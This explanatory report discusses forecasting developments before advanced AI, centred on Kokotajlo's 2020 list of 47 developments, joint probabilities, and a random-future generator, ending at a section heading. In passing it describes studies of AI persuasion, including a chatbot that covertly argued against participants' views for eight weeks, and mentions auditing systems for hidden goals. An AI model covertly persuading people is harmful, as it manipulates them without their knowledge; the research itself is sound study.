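# Listing what may happen before advanced AI, and giving each development a probability

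## Why forecasters list developments, and the probability a reader needs

Advanced AI is AI that can do nearly all the tasks people do at least as well as they can. Anyone planning for its arrival has to picture what the world will be like by then, including who governs, who makes the chips, whether the great powers are at war, and what other technologies people have. To do this, some forecasters list developments that may happen before advanced AI arrives, give each one a probability, and combine them into scenarios.

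In *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo noted that people who think about artificial general intelligence (AGI) tend to imagine it arriving in a world much like the present, even though almost everyone agrees that the world will have changed in important ways by then. By AGI he meant a system able to learn and competently perform all the tasks humans do.

Experts who look at the coming decade certainly don't expect a quiet one. Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to 2036*, surveyed 447 geostrategists and foresight practitioners for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Some 58% expected AGI by 2036, which the survey defined as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across any task. More than 40% expected another world war within the same ten years, and 70% expected China to try to take Taiwan by force. (These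 are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If 40% of a group expect a war, the group's average probability of war could be well above 40% or well below it.)

It is sometimes reasonable to assume that advanced AI will arrive in a world like today's. The best case for this assumption is in *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, though Forethought finds neither of the two arguments very convincing. The first is that progress might be so fast that nothing else has time to change much. The second is that few people would be prepared for a sudden arrival, so work done now for that case might count for more. Forethought replies that today's systems already look close to the kind that could transform whole areas of life, that technology rarely advances in one large jump, and that few people are in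 practice well placed to help if everything happens at once. The essay also suggests that one reason such worlds get so much attention is that they are easier to visualize.

How good the assumption is depends mostly on when advanced AI arrives. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They report that some leaders of frontier AI laboratories expect it within one to four years, while the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. Four years is long enough for an election or two and perhaps a war, and far more could change in twenty.

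### Two ways to plan for an unknown world

One response is to look for reasoning that should hold whatever happens. In a current version of this approach, Sarma and colleagues argue that planners should ask how to prepare for a range of possible futures instead of when AGI will arrive. They want strategies that can switch objectives, respond to surprises and survive shocks. Planners can follow this advice without predicting a particular war or invention.

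Advice that is good in every scenario tends to have little substance. Forethought sketches several paths that call for different priorities, so a funder with one budget can't treat them as the same future. If AI has modest effects until a sudden breakthrough, it makes sense to prepare now for automating safety research, and perhaps for a coordinated slowdown. If AI first changes how people find information and make decisions together, large-scale coordination may become feasible, and plans that rely on today's institutions look like a poor use of resources.

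The other response is to write down particular changes and check plans against them. For example, a plan that relies on cooperation between the United States and China should cover what happens if the two are at war. No list is complete, and whoever writes it will think of some kinds of change more readily than others. Kokotajlo considered both approaches valuable, but he spent most of his time on the first and so suspected that the second offered some easy gains.

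In practice the two overlap. Sarma and colleagues also want planners to choose triggers in advance, which are observable events that would make them rethink their plans. One of their example triggers is the kind of development a forecaster might list, an AI system that can finish multiweek software projects on its own.

### What makes a development relevant

A development is strategically relevant if it changes when advanced AI arrives, how hard advanced AI is to make safe, or who can act on it and how. Most things that happen before advanced AI arrives will do none of these. Kokotajlo marked his entries in roughly this way, with codes for timelines, technical safety and policy.

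A collapse in the supply of advanced chips would matter mainly because it would affect when advanced AI arrives, since developers train and run AI systems on those chips. Better tools for reading what an AI system is planning would matter for safety. A large war would matter in several ways. Kokotajlo expected that it might push governments towards AI with quick military uses, at the expense of safety research, and make international agreement on AI harder. How relevant a development is doesn't show how likely it is. For example, a world government would transform AI policy, but a forecaster can still think it very improbable.

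### Two developments, four combinations

Forecasters can't give the war or the chip collapse a probability until someone defines what counts as each. On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, these definitions are called resolution criteria, and small changes in them can change the probability a lot. *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (Metaculus user casens, 2022) has a separate forecast for each deadline. In November 2025 forecasters gave 0.4% for 2026 and 10% for 2028. The probability also depends on how large a loss the question specifies. In Metaculus' *Before July 1, 2027, will TSMC lose large numbers of wafers*, a question about attacks on Taiwan's largest chipmaker, forecasters gave 27.8% to a loss of 10,000 wafers in a month and 7% to a loss of 3 million in a year.

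Suppose a forecaster has settled the definitions and gives a large war a 20% probability and a chip collapse 25%. (Both figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.) These are credences, meaning the forecaster's own probabilities that the developments will happen. They are also marginal probabilities, because each is the probability of one development regardless of whether the other happens.

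Two yes-or-no developments can combine in four ways: both happen, only the war happens, only the collapse happens, or neither happens. A joint distribution gives each of the four a probability, and the four must add up to 100%. "Both" and "war only" cover every case with a war, so they must add up to the war's marginal probability, 20%. Likewise, "both" and "collapse only" must add up to 25%. The forecaster therefore only needs to estimate the probability of "both" and can get the other three by subtraction.

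The two marginal probabilities don't supply that number. They only set limits on it, which *Freedom* (2013), a paper on measuring uncertainty about probabilities, gives in general form. For marginal probabilities p and q:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, q)

The probability of both a war and a collapse could therefore be anywhere from 0%, if they never occur together, to 20%, if every war brings a collapse. Shares of people are limited in the same way. If 58% of experts expect AGI and 40% expect a world war, the share who expect both could be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

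The easiest way to estimate the probability of both developments is to assume they are independent, meaning that learning one happened wouldn't change the probability of the other. The forecaster can then multiply 0.20 by 0.25 to get 0.05, or 5%. Suppose instead that the forecaster thinks the two tend to happen together and gives "both" a probability of 12%.

| Combination | Independent | Correlated |
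|---|---|---|
| War and chip collapse | 5% | 12% |
| War only | 15% | 8% |
| Chip collapse only | 20% | 13% |
| Neither | 60% | 67% |

The war has a probability of 20% and the collapse 25% in both columns, so someone who saw only these marginal probabilities could not tell the columns apart. But the chance of both shocks has more than doubled, while the chance of at least one has fallen from 40% to 33%. A planner who wrongly assumes the shocks are independent will therefore overestimate the chance of at least one and underestimate the chance of both.

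The conditional probability of a collapse given a war follows directly from the table. Keep only the cases with a war, which make up 20%, and ask what part of them also has a collapse:

P(collapse | war) = P(both) / P(war) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 60%

Without a war, the probability of a collapse is 0.13 / 0.80, or about 16%. Given a collapse, the probability of a war is 0.12 / 0.25, or 48%. People easily confuse the probability of a war given a collapse with the probability of a collapse given a war, so a forecast is hard to use if it's unclear which one is meant.

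60% seems more believable than the 25% that independence implies. Independence is hard to defend here because AI chips depend on suppliers in Taiwan. Sherry Hsiao wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (September 2026) that the chip company Nvidia's next hardware platform relies on 150 supply partners there. OpenAI's first in-house AI chip also comes from a Taiwanese manufacturer. President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029, but Hsiao doubts that the new plants will make a difference soon enough. However, a large war could start elsewhere and spare the factories. Among the experts in the Atlantic Council survey who expected a world war, 43% named Taiwan or the East and South China Seas as the likely trigger, 25% Eastern Europe and 13% the Middle East. The conditional probability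 should therefore be high, but well short of certainty.

Forecasters sometimes give conditional probabilities directly. On Metaculus, a group of ten gave China a 70% chance of controlling half of Taiwan by 2050 if it invades, and 11% if it doesn't. Two developments can also be negatively correlated, meaning that they happen together less often than they would if they were independent. Another Metaculus group, of 19, gave an invasion a 10% chance if China disavows the use of force, and 41% if it doesn't. These groups are so small that their numbers are more useful as illustrations than as evidence about Taiwan.

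Pairs like these also allow a check. The marginal probability is a weighted average of the two conditional ones:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B | A) + P(not A) × P(B | not A)

The overall probability of an invasion therefore has to lie between 10% and 41%. Someone who accepted those two figures but put the overall probability at 50% would have incoherent probabilities, meaning that no joint distribution could produce all of them at once.

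Two developments can be correlated without one causing the other. Twelve forecasters on Metaculus gave a 10% chance that an attack would cause a large loss of Taiwanese wafers if China launches a cyberattack on the island's power grid, and a 1.1% chance if it doesn't. Even if the cyberattack ruined no wafers itself, the higher probability could make sense because the cyberattack may be a sign that a wider conflict has begun.

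Developments on a list of what may happen before advanced AI share a common cause, because they all have the same unknown deadline. For example, two otherwise unrelated developments might each have a 10% chance of happening before advanced AI if it comes soon and a 40% chance if it comes late. If the forecaster thinks soon and late are equally likely, each development has a marginal probability of 25%, and multiplying the two gives 6.25% for both. The correct figure is the average of 1% and 16%, or 8.5%. Learning that one has happened raises the probability of the other from 25% to 34%, because it suggests that advanced AI is coming late. Kokotajlo noted a version of this effect, in which scientific stagnation would slow AI research and so give wars, collapses and other events more time to happen first.

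### Forty-seven developments, 141 trillion combinations

Two developments can combine in four ways, depending on whether each one happens, and a careful person can think about all four. Each further development doubles the number of combinations, so n developments make 2^n, and ten make 1,024. A 2020 list of 47 developments that might precede AGI makes 2^47, or about 141 trillion. Judging one combination per second without stopping would take about 4.5 million years.

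How the developments depend on one another can determine whether advanced AI is likely to arrive in a world like today's. Suppose each of 47 developments has a 10% chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.9^47, or about 0.7%. If they all happen together or not at all, it is 90%. Neither extreme is realistic, but they show that the same 47 marginal probabilities are compatible with a world like today's being very unlikely or very likely.

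So every method takes a shortcut. The simplest is to assume the developments are independent, which requires only the 47 marginal probabilities. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) describes cross-impact analysis, in which experts judge how likely each event is on its own and then how likely it is given each of the others. For 47 developments, that means 47 marginal probabilities and 47 × 46 = 2,162 conditional ones. This is far fewer than 141 trillion, but already more than most experts would be willing to estimate.

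A forecaster who considers developments only in pairs can still miss how they are related. Suppose two independent developments each have a 50% chance of happening, and a third happens exactly when only one of them does. Any two of the three are independent, but knowing whether two of them happened always reveals whether the third did.

The first case is the 2020 list and the random futures people can draw from it. The next cases are a card game from the 1960s and the computed scenarios that followed it. The report then covers a chain of ten conditional steps, a search for the developments that would most change a forecast, a scenario written one period at a time, and five scenarios without probabilities. The last cases are expert panels and language models.

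## A 2020 list of 47 developments that might precede AGI

Kokotajlo published his list of 47 developments in June 2020 on the website of AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. He had started it as a research project, but decided that a "fun speculative brainstorm" worked better as a blog post. He added a button that generates random futures from probabilities the reader enters. The list is now six and a half years old, so it's possible to see how some of the entries have turned out.

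### How Kokotajlo made the list

Each entry had to be plausible and probably relevant to AI safety or AI policy. Kokotajlo found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people, searching the web and reading existing lists. The lists included Wikipedia's list of emerging technologies, the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions, and the projects of DARPA, the US military's research agency. He then narrowed down the candidates by quickly guessing how plausible and relevant each one was, and kept those he was unsure about.

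Including doubtful entries is sensible for a checklist, because an irrelevant entry wastes a few seconds of the reader's time, while a missing one can leave an unnoticed gap in a plan. It works less well for forecasting, because each doubtful entry also needs a probability, and those are the entries people have the least evidence to judge.

Kokotajlo sorted the entries into six loose categories only after he had collected them.

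| Category | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to AI | 8 | Much better computing hardware, a glut of resources |
| Technical tools | 7 | Prediction tools, persuasion tools, theorem provers |
| Human effectiveness | 8 | New forms of addiction, global catastrophe |
| Attitudes toward AGI | 5 | Public attention, investment |
| Precursors to AGI | 8 | Brain scanning, AGI that is very expensive to run |
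| Shifts in the balance of power | 11 | A leak of AI research, a large war |

Most of the inputs, tools and precursors, which together make up about half the list, are technologies, as one would expect if the list drew on Wikipedia's coverage of emerging technologies and DARPA's descriptions of its projects. A diplomat or historian would probably have listed more developments involving alliances and elections.

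Besides the codes for timelines, technical safety and policy, Kokotajlo used one for miscellaneous effects and one for how chaotic the world is. He thought chaos mattered because it favours flexible strategies over those that depend on specific predictions, and because it might make wars and new ideologies more likely. Most of the codes don't narrow the list down much. The policy code is on 40 of the 47 entries, so it is little help to someone who works on AI policy and wants to know which entries to read first. The chaos code is on 36 entries and the timelines code on 31, and ten entries have all five codes.

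### What the entries were supposed to change

Some entries matter because they would affect how suddenly advanced AI arrives, or how many groups have it. In a hardware overhang, large numbers of chips that could run powerful AI already exist before anyone has written the software. Once someone writes it, the new system's abilities and prominence could grow very quickly. Another entry is a major leak of AI research, which Kokotajlo compared to Edward Snowden's release of secrets from the US National Security Agency. If AI companies were hoarding their progress, a leak could bring advanced AI sooner and give more groups a chance to build it.

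Other developments on the list affect whether people can trust each other and reason together. Lie detectors, AI or blockchains might let people make believable promises that courts won't enforce, such as a promise to try hard at something or to commit a crime. Kokotajlo called these credible commitment mechanisms. He also listed "deterioration of collective epistemology", meaning that societies might get worse at spotting new problems, arguing about them and arriving at the truth. Propaganda, deepfakes and polarization could all contribute.

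Two entries would give people practice before advanced AI is widespread. An alignment warning shot is a convincing real-world case of an AI system failing to do what its makers intended, and it could lead to more safety work and better evidence about what goes wrong. Expensive AGI would be smarter than any human but cost so much that few could use it, so researchers could test safety plans before cheap versions spread.

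The oddest entry is probably in vitro brains, which are neural tissue grown in a dish and connected to a computer. Kokotajlo mentioned rat brain cells that learned in 2004 to partly fly a simulated fighter jet. If such tissue could do important work, safety researchers would face a very different kind of system, and the public might start to worry about AI rights. Kokotajlo wrote only one sentence about theorem provers, which might help with alignment research that involves proofs, or with some computational problems about choice.

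Kokotajlo often couldn't say whether a development would make things better or worse. Credible commitments could stabilize the world by helping people keep agreements, or destabilize it by making threats more believable. He was similarly unsure about prediction tools. A planner would need to study such developments further before deciding what to do about them.

### Why it is hard to put a number on the entries

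The entries vary greatly in breadth. Theorem provers are one kind of software, while global catastrophe includes extreme climate change, nuclear war, a pandemic, a huge volcanic eruption, a solar storm that knocks out power grids, and a geoengineering project that goes wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives each of these six a 5% chance and treats them as independent. The chance of at least one is then 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%, but if each had its own entry, all six would look unlikely. A pandemic was also already under way when the list came out, and there is no rule for whether it counted.

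A few entries are so broad that they are almost certain to happen. A shift in public attention to AGI could be a rise or a fall, and a change in investment could be a rush towards AGI or away from it. Someone who gives these 95% is probably right, but hasn't helped a planner decide which direction to prepare for. For hardware, Kokotajlo wrote separate entries for dramatic improvement and for stagnation, which works much better. The hardest to judge is a change in "the landscape of effective strategies for influencing AI development". He had reasonable things in mind, such as easy opportunities disappearing as more people look for them, but it's difficult to imagine evidence that would convince everyone the landscape had stayed the same.

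The entries also overlap. A nuclear war between great powers would be a large war and a global catastrophe. If it destroyed a chip factory or a capital city, it would also be a catastrophe in a strategically important location, and it would very likely cause a global economic collapse. Anyone counting the entries that had come true would then count this one event four times. Some entries could also help cause others. For instance, persuasion tools could damage collective epistemology, and automation could produce a resource glut.

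A subtler problem is in the question itself. Kokotajlo asked how likely each entry was to occur "in a strategically relevant way" before advanced AI. This combines two judgments in one number:

P(happens and matters) = P(happens) × P(matters | happens)

One forecaster might think persuasion tools have a 90% chance of arriving and, if they arrive, a 30% chance of mattering. Another might put those chances at 30% and 90%. Both would write down 27% as the probability that the tools arrive and matter. If the tools then arrived and had little effect, the first forecaster would have understood the situation much better, but the two forecasters' identical estimates wouldn't show this.

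Kokotajlo supplied preset probabilities for readers who didn't want to choose their own. He warned that he had spent only a few seconds on each and that the resolution criteria were ambiguous. These faults aren't serious in a brainstorm, but they mean that readers shouldn't treat the preset numbers as a forecast or expect to find out later how accurate they were.

One reader doubted that the world would be very different in strategically relevant ways by the time advanced AI arrived, but strongly approved of thinking about big changes. Kokotajlo replied that he might have been overconfident about how widely people expected important changes, because he was generalizing from the people he had talked to. He also said his bar for strategic relevance was somewhat low. If the reader's bar was higher, the two could have expected the same future and still disagreed about whether it was "importantly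 different".

### Where the entries stand in late 2026

Theorem provers have advanced the most. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems, of which 63% were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In November the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge, working with internal versions of the company's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

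Powerful theorem provers exist, but it is less clear whether they matter in the way Kokotajlo had in mind, since his only code for them was technical safety. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's October results, though he had no doubt that some would follow once mathematicians understood the ideas. As for safety, *Lean Atlas* (2026) explains that a proof checker guarantees that a proof is correct for a given formal statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. To prove that an AI system is safe, someone first has to define "safe" formally, and a correct proof based on the wrong definition could be worse than no proof.

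Persuasion tools are an example of a development that can arrive without obviously mattering. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, argued with members of the British public about policy. The debaters chose the issues and prepared in advance, but the AI still shifted people's views by 4.6 percentage points more than they did. In a separate test, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

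Kokotajlo, however, was imagining tools that people would be less able to resist with their own reasoning and evidence. The AI's persuasion looks more like very good arguing than a way around people's judgment. Its advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information very quickly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and human-length messages, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching.

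It also depends on people having the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Even after the researchers changed the platform to encourage more talk about economics, 40% of the people with the covert chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The margin of error on the 1-point figure includes zero, though a shift of that size could decide a close election. A government that hoped to control its population, one of Kokotajlo's worries, would need something much stronger.

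Prediction tools have also improved a great deal. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that professionals led the best bots by 0.26 points per question, which was not a significant difference. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

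Kokotajlo's entry was for tools "dramatically better" at predicting some important aspect of the world. A tool that only matches the best human forecasters doesn't meet that standard for people who already have access to them, but it can be much cheaper and faster. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes paying $8 for a forecast about respiratory infections and getting it in five minutes. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), he writes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A small charity has therefore gained much more than a government that always had good forecasters, so whether the development has happened depends on which of them one considers.

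Kokotajlo wrote that researchers might develop language tools, meaning AI that understands human language well, and they clearly have. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people now talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, and a system that can beat a champion debater in a written argument understands language by any practical test.

Increased investment, another development on the list, has also clearly happened. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a daily digest of AI news, Anthropic raised more than $93 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. In August, AI Forecast Ledger reported that Amazon was adding 2 million Nvidia chips to the 1 million it had already planned. Kokotajlo's example of a rush for AGI was a megaproject by a major nation, whereas this money came from companies and shareholders, but the expected effect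 is the same. He thought more investment might bring advanced AI sooner, possibly with a smaller share of the money going to safety.

Public attention is easy to score, but only because either a rise or a fall would count. Attention has almost certainly risen. Kokotajlo meant attention to AGI, so asking a chatbot for a recipe doesn't count. The Atlantic Council's survey of geostrategists is better evidence, because it covered AGI alongside world wars and Taiwan.

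The entry for interpretability tools, for example, which help people understand what an AI system is thinking and planning, has no threshold for how well the tools must work. Kokotajlo cited a weak but promising version from March 2020, three months before he published the list, so a lenient judge could say the entry had already happened. A stricter judge could wait until researchers can reliably read a system's plans.

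Brain scanning is the only one of the eight that clearly hasn't happened. Kokotajlo specified an accurate way to scan human brains at very high resolution, and nobody has mapped every connection in a human brain. He gave no figure for the resolution, but that hardly matters while the technology is so far away. His explanation of the related entry, on understanding the brain, includes a much better test that would have made a good forecasting question, which is whether scientists can simulate a tiny worm, *C. elegans*. In 2020 they had mapped all the connections between its neurons but couldn't accurately simulate its behaviour.

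Loose wording does little harm when a development has clearly happened or clearly hasn't, as with language tools and brain scanning. It matters most in borderline cases, where even a short rule for deciding whether the development has happened would help. The rules in this table are only examples, and other people might prefer stricter ones.

| Entry | What is unclear | A rule that would settle it |
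|---|---|---|
| Prediction tools | Better than whom? | An AI system beats superforecasters by a statistically significant margin on 500 public questions |
| Persuasion tools | In tests or in daily life? | A covert chatbot moves opinion by 5 points in a field experiment |
| Theorem provers | Powerful enough for what? | A safety team relies on an AI-written proof when it releases a system |
| Language tools | How well must they understand? | A chatbot matches university graduates on a named reading test |
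| Interpretability tools | How reliable? | Auditors find hidden goals in nine of ten test systems by examining only their internal workings |
| Public attention | Up or down, and by how much? | One in ten voters names AI as the top issue in a named poll |
| Investment | Up or down, and by how much? | Yearly spending on AI reaches ten times its 2020 level |
| Brain scanning | What resolution? | Scientists map every connection in one human brain |

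Kokotajlo's list also included a substantial increase in the pace of automation before advanced AI, and a forecaster could use recent evidence to argue either way on whether this has happened. Within four days in August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger carried a Stanford finding that entry-level employment was down 19% in fields affected by AI, a report that Meta had abandoned a plan to replace workers with AI agents, and an article on how AI had changed radiologists' jobs without replacing them.

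The rise in investment is hard to dismiss as irrelevant, because it may well determine how soon advanced AI arrives. A reader who expected little relevant change in 2020 has a better case with the new mathematics, which has no known practical use yet, and covert persuasion, which barely works in ordinary life. Most of these changes could also be seen as progress in AI, with much less change in the world around it. But Forethought warns that earlier AI systems could themselves transform the world before advanced AI arrives.

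### What the list missed

One reader noticed that the list had nothing on better algorithms, which can sharply reduce the data and computing power needed to train an AI system. Kokotajlo replied that he had considered an entry on new insights speeding up AI, but had left it out because it seemed too closely tied to when advanced AI would arrive. He then agreed that it deserved a place. His original reason is a little strange, given that he marked 31 other entries as relevant to timelines.

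The list includes other developments in forms that are hard to recognize. Under manufacturing consolidation, Kokotajlo pointed out that one country, or a few working together, could restrict AI research by controlling the supply of hardware. The United States started to do this in October 2022, when it limited sales of advanced AI chips to China. But the entry itself is about where companies make chips. Someone who gave it 80% would have been forecasting an industry trend, and readers could not have inferred export limits from that number. Weak AGI is also hard to recognize. Kokotajlo defined it as a system that can learn and do all the tasks humans do, but not as well as a skilled human. Today's chatbots prove famous theorems but can't do a plumber's job, so they far exceed the definition in some respects and fall short of it in others.

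The biggest omission is the general-purpose AI model. Kokotajlo expected "narrow AI" for language, and listed it separately from prediction tools, persuasion tools and theorem provers, as if different teams would build each one. The same general-purpose models have largely provided all four. Alexander describes an AI superforecaster as usually a model like ChatGPT or Claude, with extra software to guide its research. ChatGPT and Claude were also among the persuaders that beat the debaters, and Alpöge used versions of Claude for the Riemann hypothesis.

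Suppose a forecaster in 2020 had given each of these four tools a 40% chance and treated them as independent. The forecaster would have put the chance of getting all four at 0.4^4, or about 2.6%. But if a single technology was going to deliver either all of them or none, the chance of getting all four was 40%.

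## Drawing random futures from independent credences

The forecaster who multiplied 0.4 by itself four times treated the arrival of each tool as independent of the others. The "Generate Future" button, which Kokotajlo built with Asya Bergal to go with his list, treats all 47 entries the same way. The reader gives each entry a credence from 0 (certainly won't happen) to 1 (certainly will). One click then produces a possible future, which is a list of the entries that happen before advanced AI arrives.

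To simulate whether an entry happens, a computer can pick a random number between 0 and 1 and count the entry as happening if the number is below its credence. The example below does this for three of the entries, with invented numbers.

| Entry | Credence | Random number | Happens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large war | 0.20 | 0.71 | No |
| Prediction tools | 0.60 | 0.34 | Yes |
| Global economic collapse | 0.15 | 0.08 | Yes |

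Another click would use new random numbers and probably give a different future. Over thousands of clicks, a war would occur in about 20% of the futures and a collapse in about 15%, as the reader intended. But the random number for the collapse is independent of the one for the war, so a war never makes a collapse more likely. Kokotajlo called this a major limitation and described the button as very crude, though fun and "perhaps even slightly useful".

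### Why leave the choice to a computer

Kokotajlo distrusted the way he usually imagined detailed futures. He would start with an important feature, such as an AI takeover, and gradually add details that seemed to fit. This often meant making up a past to explain the ending he had chosen, whereas real events follow from what came before. A random draw gives the writer developments they didn't choose, some of them inconvenient, and the writer then has to work out how the world would get there.

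He also doubted that people can imagine futures at random. If he went down the list and tried to picture a random future, he didn't expect to include each development as often as his credence implied.

Experiments give this second worry only moderate support. In *A Re-Examination of "Bias" in Human Randomness Perception* (Warren, Gostoli and colleagues, 2017), 12 students watched 600 random 1s and 0s and then typed 600 of their own, in blocks of 20. In a random block, any particular sequence of four digits appears about 1.06 times on average. The students typed 0000 and 1111 only about 0.7 times each per block, so they were avoiding long runs. But the number of blocks containing each sequence at least once had a correlation of 0.97 with the results from a truly random source.

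Imitating a fair coin is also much easier than choosing among 47 entries with different credences, and nobody has a favourite ending for a series of coin flips, so the students' fairly good performance may not carry over. People's habit of inventing a past to fit the ending seems the better reason to use the button.

Asking a chatbot to draw the future instead is a bad idea unless it uses a real random number generator. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times to give one answer with a probability of 70% and another with 30%. It gave the first answer every time. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of cases, and when they ruled out 42, its most common answer was 37.

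GPT-4o is far behind the current models, but Jang and colleagues found that models from five other families also picked certain numbers too often. Taking the model through a sampling procedure step by step didn't help, because the procedure still relied on a random number that the model made up. If a chatbot were given 47 credences of 0.35 and always gave the likelier answer, it would return a future in which nothing on the list happens. A chatbot that can run code can easily avoid this by calling a proper random number generator.

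### Counting the developments

Kokotajlo reported that playing with the button once led him to decide that his credences were "probably systematically too high", because the futures they generated were too crazy.

Statisticians make the same kind of check, called a prior predictive check, before they fit a model to data. They simulate data from their starting assumptions and see whether the results look believable. *Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (Gabry, Simpson and colleagues, 2017) recommends flipping through many simulated datasets like a flip book. Some should be extreme but plausible, and none should be completely implausible. The paper's example is a model of air pollution around the world, in which the kind of vague assumptions that people sometimes recommend produced impossible pollution levels.

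The check is useful because assumptions that look harmless one at a time can have strange consequences together. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) gives the example of a model that predicts yes-or-no outcomes from several factors, with a mild, independent assumption about each factor's effect. With two factors, the share of "yes" outcomes varied widely across 1,000 simulations, as one might hope. With 15 factors, most simulations came out nearly all "yes" or nearly all "no".

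So drawing futures is a reasonable way to test credences, but "too crazy" could mean several things. The easiest to test is that too many developments happen. The average number of developments per future is simply the sum of the credences:

average number = p₁ + p₂ + … + p₄₇

This holds however the developments are correlated. A war with a probability of 20% happens in a fifth of futures and so adds 0.2 to the average, regardless of what else happens in those futures. In the earlier example of a war and a chip collapse, the average is 2 × 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.45 if the two are independent, and 2 × 0.12 + 0.08 + 0.13 = 0.45 if they tend to happen together.

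Suppose a reader puts 0.35 in all 47 boxes. The average future then has 47 × 0.35 = 16.45 developments, however the developments are correlated. If the reader, on reflection, expects an average of 10, either that expectation is too low or the credences are too high. An average of 10 would require credences that average about 0.21. If Kokotajlo meant that his futures had too many developments on average, his conclusion was sound, and he could also have reached it by adding up the boxes instead of using the button.

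Readers can easily enter credences that add up to more developments than they would find believable. People tend to judge each entry on its own, and many would hesitate to put less than 5% on something they can vividly imagine. Twenty entries that a reader considers barely possible, at 5% each, still add one development to the average future. *Bayesian Workflow* suggests first deciding which outcomes are believable and then choosing assumptions that produce them. For the list, this would mean choosing an average number of developments and then dividing it among the entries.

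The reader has to count each item on the list separately, even when one event would account for several. A nuclear war could account for four of the items on Kokotajlo's list, so someone who expects ten separate events might reasonably have credences that add up to 15. A single draw with many developments also proves little, because with independent credences of 0.35, about one draw in six contains 20 or more.

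### Calm worlds and turbulent worlds

The average doesn't show how much futures differ from one another. For this, statisticians use the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. For independent entries its square is the sum of p(1 − p), so with 47 credences of 0.35 it is:

√(47 × 0.35 × 0.65) ≈ 3.3

Most draws therefore contain between 13 and 20 developments. The particular developments vary from draw to draw, but the overall amount of upheaval stays about the same.

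Another forecaster might think the world before advanced AI will be either calm or turbulent, with equal probability. A calm world might be one where the great powers stay at peace and advanced AI comes soon. Each entry has a 10% chance in a calm world and a 60% chance in a turbulent one. Its marginal probability is the average of the two, 35%, so this forecaster would put the same numbers in the boxes. But calm worlds have 4.7 developments on average and turbulent ones 28.2. Each is 11.75 away from the overall average of 16.45, and including the smaller variation within each kind of world gives a standard deviation of about 12.

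| Number of developments | Independent draws | Half calm, half turbulent |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 16.45 | 16.45 |
| Standard deviation | 3.3 | 12.1 |
| Chance of 5 or fewer | 0.01% | 34% |
| Chance of 13 to 20 | 78% | 0.6% |
| Chance of 28 or more | 0.05% | 29% |

The button would almost never show this forecaster a world they expect. They give a world with five or fewer developments a probability of about a third, but they would have to click about 7,000 times on average to see one. Nearly four fifths of the draws would be middling worlds that they consider very unlikely. If they used the draws to judge plans, they would reject any plan that only works in a quiet world, even though they think quiet worlds are about as likely as not.

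The correlations behind this are moderate. For any two entries, learning that one has happened raises the probability of the other from 35% to 53%. Learning of a war raises the probability of a chip collapse more, from 25% to 60%. But 47 entries make 1,081 pairs, and the combined effect of a moderate correlation in every pair is large.

Changing the credences can't solve this. With 47 independent entries, the standard deviation of the number of developments that happen is at most about 3.4, which occurs when every credence is 0.5. To get 28 or more developments in three draws out of ten, a reader would have to raise every credence to about 0.55, and then draws with few developments would almost never occur.

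Ignoring correlations can even make correct credences look too high. Suppose calm worlds are three times as likely as turbulent ones, and each entry has a 10% chance of happening in a calm world and a 70% chance in a turbulent one. Each entry then has a marginal probability of 25%, and an average of 11.75 developments happen. Half of all worlds have five or fewer developments, but only about 1% of independent draws do. A forecaster who knows the world will probably be calm would find nearly every draw too eventful, and might lower credences that were correct.

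The count test therefore has to use the average over all the worlds the reader considers possible, including the unlikely turbulent ones, rather than the most likely world. Kokotajlo didn't explain whether his futures contained too many developments or just odd ones, or what he compared them with. His conclusion may have been right, but the craziness of the futures alone doesn't establish it.

### Strange combinations

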